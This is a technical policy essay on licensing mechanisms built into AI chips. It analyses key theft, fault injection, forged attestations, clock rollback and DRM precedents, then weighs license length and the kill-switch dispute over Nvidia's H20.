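### Theft of signing keys

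The authorizer signs licenses with one key, and the manufacturer signs firmware with another. A thief who has the license key can create licenses for any chip that trusts it. These licenses must still specify a chip and an amount of work, and the chip still counts them. An inspector may therefore be able to detect the theft from the chip's record of used licenses.

A thief who has the firmware key can write firmware that ignores the counter or replaces the authorizer's public key with his own, and secure boot will accept it. Petrie adds that nobody has to steal the key, because an employee of the manufacturer could insert a hidden weakness into an official release or get the company to sign a modified one.

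The ratchet's gap also makes a stolen key hard to replace. In Petrie's design the authorizer's public key is inside the firmware, so the authorizer can change it only through a new release, and chips with the old release continue to trust the stolen key. An owner with forged licenses has good reason not to update, and refusing him genuine ones has no effect. The H100 brief also mentions key revocation, which lets a chip stop trusting a compromised firmware key, but the revocation instruction has to reach the chip, and the owner may be able to block it.

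Petrie's answer to theft of the license key is joint signing by several regulators. Suppose there are three, each with a 1 percent chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year, and the thefts are independent. If a license needs any two signatures, the chance that thieves get enough keys is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,400. If it needs all three signatures, the chance falls to one in a million, but any one regulator can then block every license by refusing to sign or losing its key. If each is unavailable 1 percent of the time, a rule of three out of three stops licensing about 3 percent of the time, and a rule of two out of three only 0.03 percent.

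The thefts would not be independent if all three regulators kept their keys in the same model of security device. Joint signing also gives little protection if two of the regulators approve whatever the third sends them. As in the fraud with prepaid electricity tokens, the keys would be safe and the signatures genuine, but nobody would have checked the requests.

Requiring three signatures on a license achieves little if one company can sign firmware that ignores licenses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the licensing mechanism unless several international parties had agreed to it. Each party could build the firmware from its source code and compare the result with the update file before signing. This would make it much harder for a dishonest employee to secretly change the firmware, and might have caught Nvidia's development driver, but it would also delay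 urgent fixes.

A manufacturer could update the firmware on existing chips to require several signatures on a license. However, the check on the firmware itself starts in boot code that nobody can change after manufacture. For chips already sold, the parties could instead split the manufacturer's private key into shares and use them together to produce one ordinary signature for the firmware. But the manufacturer has already held the complete key and can't prove that no copy remains.

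### Errors that an attacker causes

Fault injection means deliberately disturbing a running chip so that it makes an error at a moment that suits the attacker. Code normally relies on the processor to carry out every instruction as written, so even a bug-free license check can produce the wrong answer if the processor executes an instruction incorrectly during the comparison.

The effect of an error depends on which step it disrupts. If the firmware checks once a second whether any allowance remains, an error in one check gives the owner one extra second of work. An error in the boot code could let the chip start unapproved firmware, which would skip all the later checks. Designers should therefore protect the signature check at startup most heavily.

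Repeating a check helps if one disturbance is unlikely to affect both checks. If an attacker defeats a single check once in 10,000 attempts, and each attempt requires a ten-second restart, the attack will succeed after about 28 hours on average. If the chip requires two independent checks to agree, the average rises to about 32 years. The actual time would be far shorter if both checks use the same circuit a moment apart. The chip should also refuse to run by default, so that it stays stopped if it skips an instruction.

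Sensors for abnormal voltage or temperature add protection but also cause false alarms. O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on such protection concerns smartcards and small controllers, which use far less power than an AI chip drawing hundreds of watts.

Fault injection, like other physical attacks, is usually hard to scale across many chips unless it reveals a secret that other chips share. Therefore, no chip should contain a secret that works on another chip.

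### Forged attestations

An authorizer that reads a chip's attestation relies on the signing key staying inside the hardware. In 2025, two groups of attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, showed that this assumption could fail on servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that both extracted secrets from trusted execution environments (TEEs) through physical access to the machine's memory.

Both exploited the way current server processors encrypt memory. Under the same key, identical data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. Their designers assumed that no attacker could observe the connection between processor and memory. An older version of Intel's SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack because its encryption changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel gave up this protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory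 from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The server version also lost its protection against replay.

Researchers extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's system classed as trusted, which let them sign a report with any content they liked. Their equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000. Intel told them that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will resist this kind of attack.

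Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own, but they did not extract Nvidia's key. This result is narrower than some accounts suggest. The Hacker News (2025) quoted the researchers' statement that the stolen keys could be used to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing. The H100's memory is in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues consider opening that package difficult and likely to damage the chip. The attack relied on the false assumption that a valid GPU report must come from the GPU in the computer presenting it. A verifier can prevent this by checking the GPU's identity and requiring a reply to a fresh challenge that also identifies the computer.

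*πCreds* (2026), which proposes a system that depends on TEEs, concedes that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". In offline licensing, a chip that compares a license with its own counter does not use attestations, so a forged attestation cannot make it accept an old license. But an authorizer may use attestations to confirm that a chip has raised its ratchet, used up its earlier licenses or reached a certain time. An owner with a stolen key could report a ratchet of 7 for a chip that is still at 5, and keep requesting licenses while hoarding the old ones.

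A report can also be false when the key is safe. O'Gara and colleagues caution that a secure module can process corrupted input correctly and still produce untrustworthy output. If firmware reads the counter for the module, compromised firmware can report 40 when the counter is at 43, and the module will sign the false number with a valid signature. The module should read the counter and the clock directly, and include the authorizer's nonce in the same signed message.

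To limit the damage from one stolen key, O'Gara and colleagues propose a registry that links each chip's public key to its owner. Each chip should generate its own key pair, so that no copy of the private key exists elsewhere. A thief would then have to extract a key from every chip whose reports he wanted to forge.

Some services that depend on TEEs have responded by accepting only processors in known, guarded locations. *TEE Anchor* also describes data centers run by cloud providers as better protected against physical attacks. This protection is useful to an authorizer that trusts the cloud provider, but not when the suspected attacker is the data center's owner, who controls the guards.

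### What a proof can add

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. The proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only some. A license check is a good candidate because it is short and its rules are exact.

Let *c* be the largest license ID the chip has used. The firmware accepts license *i* only if *i* > *c*, and it sets *c* to *i* before it credits any cycles. A four-step proof shows that the firmware never credits the same license twice.

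1. Suppose the chip credits license *i* and later credits it again.
2. Before crediting it the first time, the firmware set *c* to *i*.
3. The counter never falls, so *c* is still at least *i* at the second attempt.
4. The condition *i* > *c* is then false, and the firmware rejects the license. This contradicts the supposition.

Step 3 assumes that the hardware never lets the counter decrease. If the owner lowers it to *i* − 1, the firmware accepts the license again, even though it is following its instructions exactly. Steps 2 and 4 assume that the chip is running this firmware and that the processor executes it correctly. If the owner has loaded other firmware, the proof doesn't apply to the program on the chip. If someone causes an error during step 4, the chip doesn't follow the written rule.

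A proof about a license with an end date must also assume a maximum clock error. Firmware verified for a clock that runs at most 1 percent slow will stop a chip too late if the owner slows the clock by 30 percent.

Within these limits, a proof can exclude mistakes that testers easily miss. It can show that no number in a license makes the allowance wrap around to an enormous value, and that a power cut between any two instructions never leaves a license credited but unmarked. It can also cover every message the owner might send, in any order, which matters given what Gu and colleagues found about the H100's command queue.

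O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify every component under all conditions, and suggest focusing on the most critical ones. Small, separate security modules are easier to verify than a whole TEE. They cite Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, as examples of attacks that arise between layers of a system. Software that is correct under the processor's published specification can still leak secrets through behavior the specification omits.

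A proof also has to cover the file that the manufacturer ships. Even a flawless proof of Nvidia's mining limiter would not have stopped driver 470.05 from removing the restriction in March 2021. The system that signs releases should therefore sign a file only if its hash matches that of the verified version.

### Taking the decision away from the firmware

A manufacturer can reduce its dependence on firmware by putting the license check in fixed circuits. Petrie's security blocks take this approach furthest, with thousands of separate checks on each chip. A more modest version would keep most of the licensing logic in firmware and enforce only a few rules in hardware. The hardware could, for example, stop the arithmetic units whenever the allowance reaches zero, and raise the allowance only after checking a signature itself. Flawed firmware could then lose or delay licenses but could not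 create allowance.

Fixed circuits cannot be changed after manufacture, so nobody can install a bad update, but a mistake in the original design lasts as long as the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regular replacement limits this problem, since AI chips may last around three years and each new generation can correct the faults of the previous one. This helps somewhat with frontier training clusters, which need new chips anyway, but less with controlling older chips that remain useful.

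Another approach makes the chip's work depend on a key that the hardware releases only at the right counter value. Compromised firmware can ignore the result of a comparison, but it cannot work without a key it does not have. Let *s* be a secret stored in the chip and *n* the counter's value. The hardware calculates a key

*k*ₙ = *H*(*s*, *n*),

where *H* is a hash function. License *n* contains something the chip needs, encrypted with *k*ₙ. Once the counter has passed *n*, the hardware can no longer calculate that key, and the old license is useless.

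For this to work, the hardware has to raise the counter as part of each release. Otherwise, flawed firmware could leave it at *n* and open the same license again. The hardware also has to send the decrypted material straight to the circuits that need it, because firmware that could read the material could save a copy. The material could be the key a GPU needs to start, or the calibration values for its connections to other components, both of which O'Gara and colleagues mention when they discuss how a chip might disable itself after tampering. The hardware must erase the material when the allowance runs out, so the meter and the halt need protection too. The authorizer would have to store *s* for every chip, or rely on the manufacturer to prepare the encrypted part of each license.

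Current chips do something similar with the identity of their firmware. Gu and colleagues describe how the H100 combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to produce its attestation key. Altered firmware results in a different key, so it can't sign reports as the approved version. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs release the keys for a confidential session only after attestation passes, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Neither arrangement depends on a counter. An owner can also switch off confidential computing and use the GPU without those keys, so withholding them would not stop the owner from training a model.

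It is also hard to check what a manufacturer has built, a weakness that open roots of trust address. A root of trust is the component that starts first and checks everything after it. OpenTitan, which Google started, and Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded, publish designs for such components. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends using one of them for its security processor. With an open design, regulators from several countries could inspect the same circuit and code. Gu and colleagues, by contrast, had to infer the H100's start-up sequence from patents and a forum post.

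Publishing the design does not close the gap in the ratchet or protect the signing keys. Someone would still have to write, sign and correct the license rules, which would be additional firmware. The chipmaker also has to connect the root of trust to its own fuses, clock and power supply, and a flaw in those connections would not appear in the published design. O'Gara and colleagues expect chipmakers to resist publishing more than the mechanism, to protect their intellectual property.

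The developers of an open root of trust can correct its circuits in the next version, but chips already made will keep the old ones. An authorizer would therefore have to approve a particular version as built into a particular chip.

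## What software licensing and DRM experience shows

Software companies and film distributors have spent decades enforcing expiry dates and usage limits on machines that their customers control. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes an early example in *Copyright and DRM*. In 1981 he worked for a company whose stock control software displayed a fault number every few months and told the customer to call technical support. The number was an encrypted form of the customer's license number. A genuine customer received a password that kept the software running for another few months, and anyone else got a visit from a salesman. A customer who understood the scheme could easily have defeated it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who called the office.

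Later products could not count on the customer's ignorance, so they had to store some record of the time and check it.

### Clock checks in licensing software

FlexNet Embedded, a licensing product from Revenera, stores the latest time it has accepted, called the anchor. When a program requests a license, FlexNet compares the anchor with the computer's clock. According to Revenera's *Clock Windback Detection Implementation Example*, it concludes that someone has set the clock back if

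anchor > current time + tolerance.

The software vendor chooses the tolerance and an update frequency. A license request raises the anchor only if the clock has passed it by more than the update frequency. FlexNet does not check the time between requests.

In Revenera's example, both settings are 24 hours. Revenera confirms that a customer whose license has just expired could then set the clock back by less than a day and use the license again. The comparison checks each backward step separately and never adds them up. A clock set back 23 hours every day would advance only one hour a day, so a 30-day license would last 720 days without triggering the check. Revenera advises raising the anchor at every request, but this leaves the tolerance unchanged. An AI chip that tolerates clock corrections should keep a running total of them in protected memory and stop when the total reaches a limit.

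The check for clock rollback also has to be turned on. In the forum thread *System clock rollback* (2009), a developer reported that customers could revive an expired license by changing the date. He was told that he had to enable detection in his own code. Revenera gave another developer similar advice about FlexNet Embedded, where detection is off by default. In both cases, the check worked only if the company using the licensing product configured it correctly. AI chip manufacturers should permanently enable the check before a chip leaves the factory.

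Thales' Sentinel keeps its own time, called the V-Clock. *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock* explains that Sentinel's license manager reads the computer's clock once at startup and then measures time itself, so later changes to the computer's clock have no effect. After a restart, the license manager compares the computer's clock with its last recorded time. If the computer's clock is more than 24 hours behind, programs with time-limited licenses stop until it catches up. The 24-hour margin allows for customers who travel between time zones.

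Sentinel stores license data in a hardware key that plugs into the computer or, for software-only licenses, on the customer's hard drive. The replay argument applies to data on the hard drive unless something outside the drive holds a newer value. The V-Clock also can't measure how long a computer has been off. Thales acknowledges that the V-Clock gives less control than the battery-powered clock in some of its hardware keys.

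CodeMeter, from the German company Wibu-Systems, comes closest to an offline license for a chip. In its hardware version, the license, clock and counters are in a dongle, a small device that the customer plugs into the computer. *Scalable Software Protection and Flexible Licensing* (Kügler, 2009), a company white paper, explains how a customer renews a license without a network connection.

1. The customer's computer creates a file with the dongle's serial number and the current content of its license area.
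2. The customer sends this file to the software company, which returns an update file for that dongle.
3. The dongle loads the update and raises a counter, after which it rejects the same update file.

The update can extend an end date or add units to a usage counter. Wibu-Systems was therefore selling offline renewal with replay protection by 2009, though the device was small and its likely attackers were much less determined than the owner of a smuggled AI cluster.

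Wibu-Systems' *CodeMeter Developer Guide 7.0* (2019) says that a license with an end date works only while both the dongle's own clock and its certified time, which comes from a time server, are earlier than that date. CodeMeter also uses the end date and the usage counter to calculate the key that decrypts the program, so altering either one produces a wrong key. An AI chip could use a similar counter-dependent key to limit the damage from compromised firmware.

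Kügler claims that nobody can set the dongle's clock back or reset its counters by restoring a backup. These are the manufacturer's own claims. He claims less for the version without a dongle, which compares the end date with the computer's clock and tries to detect manipulation.

### Clocks and usage records in DRM

PlayReady, Microsoft's DRM system, lets device makers choose between two kinds of clock. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* defines a Secure Clock as a tamper-resistant hardware clock that must get its time from an approved service. An Anti-rollback Clock can get its time from any source, and the device periodically verifies that it has advanced. A device with neither clock cannot use licenses that expire.

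Microsoft's *License and Policies* requires a PlayReady device to have its trusted clock set, compare the time with the license's end date, and refuse an expired license. If the clock is not set, PlayReady reports an error instead of trusting a default date. Since version 4.5, the license server can also supply the time. A device that switches to this method may have to replace the time-limited licenses it already holds. If an authorizer improved the clocks of AI chips already in service, it might also have to replace the licenses their owners had stored.

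Google's Widevine, another DRM system, keeps a usage table of how a device has used its stored licenses. A generation number lets the device detect an old copy of the table. The source code of Chromium, the open-source browser project, lists two results for a mismatch in this number, a warning and an error. A power cut can cause a small mismatch, so a designer might want to treat it more leniently than a large one.

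This kind of leniency would be risky for AI chips, because if a chip accepted a record that was one step out of date, its owner might regain a whole license. A chip that keeps both its old and new records until its counter rises does not need such leniency.

### Honest users locked out

A clock check can also block a customer who has done nothing wrong. If a computer's clock is accidentally a year ahead when a program requests a license, FlexNet raises its anchor to the wrong date. When the customer corrects the clock, FlexNet detects that the clock has gone back a year. Revenera's *Clock windback detection with an FlexNet Embedded client* says the error lasts until the real date catches up with the anchor, unless the customer gets a new response from the license server.

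An older FlexNet check treated files dated in the future as evidence that the computer's clock had been changed, although such files can have other causes. According to *License error*, an IBM support page for one of its software products, a single such file could trigger a license error, even if it came from another user. IBM told customers to search for files dated up to ten years ahead and change their dates.

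CodeMeter users have had trouble because they were offline. Lambda Research's *License failure system time between computer and CmContainer differs by too much* warns that software may not start on a computer that can't reach a time server. Smode's *System Time between computer and CmContainer differs too much* tells users to update the dongle's certified time on a computer with an internet connection. A user can carry a dongle to another computer, but the owner of an AI cluster can't do that with 10,000 chips. The owner would need to be able to bring a time update to the chips, such as a signed answer to a challenge.

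These failures affected individual customers, but in 2010 a clock fault stopped a large share of the world's PlayStation 3 consoles on the same day. The internal clock in older models treated 2010 as a leap year, according to Sony's statement in GamesIndustry.biz's *Sony gives the all-clear over PS3 clock bug* (2010). After 28 February the clock moved to 29 February, a date that did not exist, and the consoles showed 31 December 1999. The Independent's *PlayStation 3 restored to normal service after day of crisis* (2010) explains that the fault struck in every time zone because the hardware clocks all used universal time.

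Owners of older PlayStation 3s could not connect to Sony's network, play downloaded games or play some recent games on disc. Alexander (2010) reports that the fault also affected offline games that needed to synchronize Trophies, the awards for in-game achievements. Sony told these owners not to use their consoles. *Tens of millions of PlayStation 3s disabled by bug* (Fritz, 2010) reports that Sony had sold 23.8 million PlayStation 3s by June 2009, before the unaffected slim model went on sale.

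The problem ended when the faulty clock reached 1 March, about a day later. If the error had not corrected itself, Sony would have needed a way to repair consoles that could not go online. Air-gapped AI chips cannot go online either, so a lasting clock fault in them would also need an offline repair. A designer can avoid this fault by having the chip compare counts of seconds, which need no leap-year rule, and leaving calendar dates to the authorizer's computers.

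The PlayStation 4's internal clock ran on a small battery that would eventually die. Destructoid's *Sony fixed the looming PS4 CMOS battery issue* quotes the modder Lance McDonald, who explained that Trophies relied on a hidden clock that players could not change, so they could not fake an earlier date for an award. If the battery was dead, the console had to check the time with Sony's server. GamesRadar's *PS4 internal battery issue has apparently been fixed by Sony* describes a test in which an offline console without its battery could not start any game, downloaded or on disc.

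Sony had sold more than 100 million of these consoles, so the failure could have become widespread if Sony shut down the server. Firmware version 9.00 removed the dependence in 2021, but Sony did not mention this in its release notes, according to Video Games Chronicle's *PS4’s latest system update reportedly stops it losing functionality*. TechRadar's *Sony finally fixes the PS4 system clock battery issue* reports that a console with a dead battery could now run games and award Trophies, though the Trophies had no date.

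Sony could let the games run because it lost only the date on an award. An authorizer cannot let a chip with a dead clock keep working, or owners would have a reason to remove the battery. Thales's battery-powered keys normally stop accepting time-limited licenses when the battery dies, but the software company can let them switch to the weaker V-Clock. A better fallback for AI chips would be to allow a small, fixed amount of work, counted by the usage meter, while the owner asks the authorizer for a new time. The chip would have to record that it had used this reserve so that the owner could not claim it twice.

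### The argument from DRM's record

Critics of on-chip licensing can draw on DRM's history for a simple argument.

1. The device is in the hands of the person it is supposed to restrict.
2. People in that position have repeatedly broken DRM.
3. Licensing for AI chips is like DRM in the ways that matter.
4. Someone will therefore break it too.

The first premise is true of any offline license, and there is plenty of evidence for the second. Anderson describes how hobbyists competed to remove copy protection from new programs, and concludes in *Copyright and DRM* that "the kids with the debuggers would always break your scheme eventually". *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (2023) counted 53 public records of security flaws in Widevine and PlayReady since 2014. The count is weak evidence of how serious the flaws were. It may also be too low, because US copyright law restricted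 researchers from analyzing DRM, and regulators did not widen the exemptions until 2018.

Hardware protection has a better record than software protection. Fora Soft, a video software company, writes that the software-only level of Widevine has been publicly broken since 2019, while no public method breaks the hardware level on every device. Attackers have extracted keys from individual devices, and Google then revokes those keys. The Fora Soft source is a company blog, and a government that had found a general method would be unlikely to publish it. Anderson similarly writes that, among older products, a dongle that did an essential part of a program's work was much harder to remove than one that only confirmed its presence.

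Many business software companies also dropped copy protection for commercial reasons. Anderson notes that it annoyed paying customers, caused trouble when a hard disk failed, and prevented some copying that would later have led to sales. An authorizer of AI chips gains nothing from unlicensed use, so it would have less reason to drop protection. The second premise is therefore well supported for software on ordinary computers, but less well supported for dedicated hardware.

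### Copying a film and unlocking a chip

The third premise is the doubtful one. Every copy of a film is the same, so one person who extracts it can supply everyone, and the publisher may lose control of it completely. But attackers who defeat 1 percent of AI chips by physical means gain only 1 percent of the computing power, and the other 99 percent of chips still need licenses.

DRM also has to show viewers the film it protects, so the decrypted picture has to leave the protected system. An AI chip, by contrast, can do its work without revealing the secrets that enforce its license.

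But a firmware bypass can spread like a film, because others need only a copy of the program that exploits the flaw. Let *F* be the cost of finding a method and *c* the cost of applying it to one chip. The cost per chip for an owner of *n* chips is

*F*/*n* + *c*.

Suppose *F* is $20 million for both a firmware flaw and a physical method. Applying the firmware flaw costs almost nothing per chip, while the physical method costs $10,000 per chip in labor, equipment and damaged chips.

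| Number of chips | Firmware bypass, cost per chip | Physical bypass, cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $210,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $10,200 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Making a flaw harder to find raises *F*, which deters small owners but hardly matters to the largest ones. An authorizer worries mainly about the largest owners, so it has to raise *c*. Even then, a cost of $10,200 per chip would not stop an owner who expected to earn more than that from each unlocked chip.

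Computing power can't be copied, but a trained model is a file and can be. An owner who unlocks enough chips for one large training run can share the model with others who have never unlocked a chip. The experience with DRM therefore applies to the finished model, although the owner still has to unlock thousands of chips to produce it.

### Rohlf's case and the replies

Rohlf (2024), in an essay on the CNAS and RAND proposals, writes that on-chip governance is "conceptually very similar" to DRM. He argues that the mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value, because opponents would find and exploit any flaw, but he does not conclude that it must fail.

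He expects a state to extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, and to try to steal the source code or break into the devices of the engineers who wrote it. Hiding how the firmware works would therefore provide no security. He also thinks a state that can obtain many chips to practice on could succeed at physical attacks. The manufacturer can't easily fix flaws found later on chips that an opponent controls.

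Like the calculation above, Rohlf's standard for a good design concerns how the attacker's costs grow. At best, he writes, they would rise in proportion to the number of chips. A memory error that lets attackers run their own code would fail this standard, because the same attack would work on every chip. A design does better if the attacker needs custom equipment to extract a different key from each chip. Rohlf suggests a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's key from tiny, random manufacturing differences.

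CNAS had already cited the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a counterexample to the pessimistic view of DRM. Rohlf agrees that it has largely withstood attack in recent years, but argues that a way around export controls would be worth far more than a way to modify an iPhone, so opponents would spend more to find one. He is right that the reward matters, so although the Secure Enclave shows that a company can build a strong security module into a mass-produced device, it doesn't show that the module would withstand a state that wanted to run a forbidden cluster.

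Other parts of the proposals answer Rohlf more directly. Petrie's embedded off-switch meets Rohlf's standard for physical attacks, as long as its blocks do not share a design flaw. An authorizer can also inspect tamper-evident chips, as CNAS suggests, whereas film publishers could never inspect their customers' homes. A cluster of 100,000 chips is much harder to hide than a copied film. However, inspections do not help in a country that refuses them, which is the case Rohlf has in mind.

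An authorizer may also be satisfied with a defense that only delays attacks, as one music software company was. Kügler quotes the company, which hoped its CodeMeter protection would last six months and reported no successful attack after more than three years. If an AI chip has a life of around three years, a defense that held for two would cover most of it. But a firmware flaw found in the first month would affect the whole generation, including unsold chips unless the manufacturer corrected them before shipping.

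Rohlf's remaining objection is that an opponent who can buy or make fast enough chips without a license check has no need to break the protected ones. Rohlf points to 18 semiconductor projects that China had signaled it would start in 2024, though he accepts that competitive chips might be several years away. Older chips without a license check will also remain in use for years after the first licensed ones go on sale. Better security on the new chips cannot solve this problem, and would give a determined buyer more reason to look for the old ones.

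## How long a license should last

Even if nobody breaks the licensing system, a long license can let an owner keep using the chips for weeks after the authorizer withdraws permission. Shorter licenses reduce this delay but require more renewals, and each renewal could fail and stop lawful work.

A chip can't distinguish a refusal to renew its license from an accidental failure of the licensing system, so a chip that can keep working through a two-week failure can also keep working for two weeks after a refusal.

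### Use after the authorizer withdraws permission

Suppose a chip uses one license after another, each of length *L*, and the authorizer stops signing licenses at a random moment. The time left on the current license is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*, so the chip keeps running for *L*/2 on average and *L* at most. Each stored license adds another *L* to both figures. With 30-day licenses, the chip keeps running for 15 days on average and 30 at most. If its owner has stored two more licenses, it keeps running for 75 days on average and 90 at most.

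The average applies only if the owner doesn't expect the withdrawal. An owner who is about to break a license condition can load a new license first, so an authorizer should plan for the maximum.

These figures are for licenses that limit time. A license that limits operations lasts longer on a chip that does less work. If it allows seven days of operations at full use, it lasts 17.5 days at 40 percent use (7/0.4) and 70 days at 10 percent. The owner gets no extra computation, so the longer duration matters only if the authorizer needs the chip to stop by a certain date.

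The longest acceptable license depends on what the authorizer wants to prevent. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips needed about 13.6 days for a training run of 10^26 operations. An owner who had just loaded 30-day licenses could complete two such runs after the authorizer withdrew permission. With one-day licenses, the owner could complete about 7 percent of one run.

Shorter licenses help less if the authorizer is slow to discover that it should refuse to issue them. Petrie expects stolen chips to stop working soon because they need frequent licenses, but a smuggler could keep getting licenses by submitting false applications. If inspectors took 60 days on average to expose a false application, shortening licenses from 30 days to one would reduce average unauthorized use only from 75 days to 60.5.

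Inspections would achieve more if they were more frequent, and license renewals could help with this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an authorizer could renew a license only if the chip reports its activity or location. Chips with shorter licenses would then also report more often.

### Lawful work that stops

If each renewal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing and stopping the chip, an owner of 100,000 chips can expect about one chip to stop every day with daily renewal, or every 30 days with 30-day renewal.

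One halted chip can stall a whole training run if the chips are synchronized, meaning that they all combine their results at the end of each step before any of them starts the next. If one chip in a 100,000-chip run stops, the others have to wait while the operator replaces it and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. If this takes an hour, the run loses 100,000 chip-hours.

| License length | Average use after withdrawal | Maximum | Maximum with one stored license | Halts per year | Work lost to halts |
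|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 1 day | 2 days | 365 | 4.2% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14 days | 52 | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days | 12 | 0.14% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 180 days | 4 | 0.05% |

Renewing early would prevent most of these halts, because the chip could try again before its current license ran out. If two attempts fail independently, both will fail once in 10 billion renewals, so with daily renewal the whole cluster would halt about once in 270 years. A second attempt would not help if the cause were permanent, such as damaged memory.

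A failure at the authorizer is more serious because it can stop every chip at once. Suppose an owner renews seven-day licenses daily, and each renewal resets the allowance to seven days. His chips always have at least six days left, so they can keep running through a six-day outage. But they will also run for six to seven days after the authorizer decides to stop renewing, compared with an average of 3.5 days if he renewed only when each license ended.

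### Balancing the two errors

An authorizer could estimate the best license length from the costs of both errors. Let *p* be the chance that a renewal stops a chip, and *h* the cost of that halt. Let *w* be the chance per day that the authorizer withdraws permission, and *e* the harm from each day a chip runs after that. The expected cost per chip per day is

*ph*/*L* + *weL*/2.

The first term is the cost of halts, which falls as licenses get longer. The second is the harm from use after withdrawal, which rises. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

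*L* = √(2*ph*/*we*).

In the example above, *p* is 1 in 100,000 and *h* is 100,000 chip-hours, or about 4,167 chip-days. Suppose the authorizer withdraws permission once every ten years on average. The best license length is about 17 days if the authorizer considers a day of unauthorized use as bad as a lost day of lawful use, and 1.7 days if it considers unauthorized use 100 times as bad.

The square-root relationship is useful even though the inputs are invented. If one owner is a quarter as likely as another to lose permission, that owner's licenses should last twice as long, other things being equal.

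The formula assumes that harm grows steadily with time, which is wrong if the main danger is one completed training run. In that case the authorizer should first set a maximum license length shorter than the run, and then make renewals reliable enough for lawful owners. On a chip that burns a fuse for each license, the number of spare fuses also limits how short licenses can be.

### Stockpiling

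The spare licenses that prevent interruptions also let an owner keep running the chip after being refused new licenses. Suppose he receives a seven-day license every week but runs the chip only every other week. After a year he has 26 unused licenses, enough to run the chip for another six months.

To limit how many unused licenses an owner can hold, the authorizer can require the chip to attest to the largest license ID it has used. If the chip reports 40 and the owner may keep one spare, the authorizer will sign license 41 but not 42. The owner would gain only by forging a report, because replaying an old one shows a lower ID and makes him appear to have more unused licenses.

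The report shows that the chip has loaded a license, but not that it has done the work. In Petrie's procedure, the chip loads another license only after a restart or when its allowance reaches zero, so the owner can't build up a large allowance. In a design that adds new licenses to the existing allowance, the owner could load all 26 at once and truthfully report them as used. With that design, the attestation should also include the remaining allowance.

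Lawful owners need fewer spare licenses if the authorizer can replace lost ones quickly. The authorizer can safely resend the same license, because the chip accepts each ID only once. It needs to issue a license with a new ID only if the chip has already marked the old one as used, for example just before a power cut.

### When the clock or counter is in doubt

A chip may detect that its clock has restarted, or that its records do not match its counter. Often it can't distinguish a fault from tampering. The designer has to choose whether the chip then stops completely, runs at reduced speed or keeps running for a grace period.

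A dishonest owner gains nothing from a full stop, but a saboteur could use one to shut down somebody else's chips. For example, someone who could trigger the error sensors described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* across a data center could reset every block's allowance and stop all work there. Preventing such misuse is one of the paper's security goals. A full stop also means that a clock fault shared by many chips, like the one that locked out PlayStation 3 owners in 2010, would shut down every affected chip.

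Reduced speed lets the owner save his work and look for the fault, but without a time limit he can eventually do any amount of work. At the 1 percent speed in the RAND scheme, the 13.6-day training run would take 3.7 years. At 10 percent it would take 136 days, which a patient owner might accept, so the chip should also limit the total work it does at reduced speed.

Slowing a chip also does little to help a lawful owner during a synchronized run, because one chip at 1 percent speed slows all the others. It is more useful for chips that work separately, such as those answering individual users' questions.

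A grace period lets the chip continue at full speed for a fixed time. An owner whom the authorizer has refused a license could deliberately cause a fault to get this extra time. The authorizer should therefore count the grace period as part of the license. If it wants chips to stop within 14 days, it could issue 12-day licenses with a two-day grace period.

If only the clock may be unreliable, the chip can measure the grace period by computation done instead of time, and use its counter to record that the grace period has been granted. If the counter may be unreliable, the owner may be able to reuse old licenses, so it is safer for the chip to stop working until the authorizer has answered a fresh challenge. A designer who wants a grace period even then could reserve a separate fuse to record it.

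Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG chip without a valid license could still perform a basic set of safe actions. For instance, it might keep running an approved model but refuse to train a new one. The owner could try to disguise forbidden work as a safe action, so the security processor would have to reliably distinguish the two.

### The dispute over kill switches

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and supporting documents. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator was concerned partly because American AI experts had described Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies as mature.

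The following week, Nvidia published a post in English and Chinese rejecting kill switches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. In the post, Reber, the company's chief security officer, compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He notes that hospitals and air traffic controllers rely on equipment with Nvidia processors.

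He also cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers found fundamental flaws in it.

*China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 12 August 2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. This is weak evidence that fear of a shutdown drove the decision, because the authorities may have had other reasons, such as supporting Chinese chipmakers. But they would have a much stronger reason to discourage use of a chip that needed a foreign government's permission to run.

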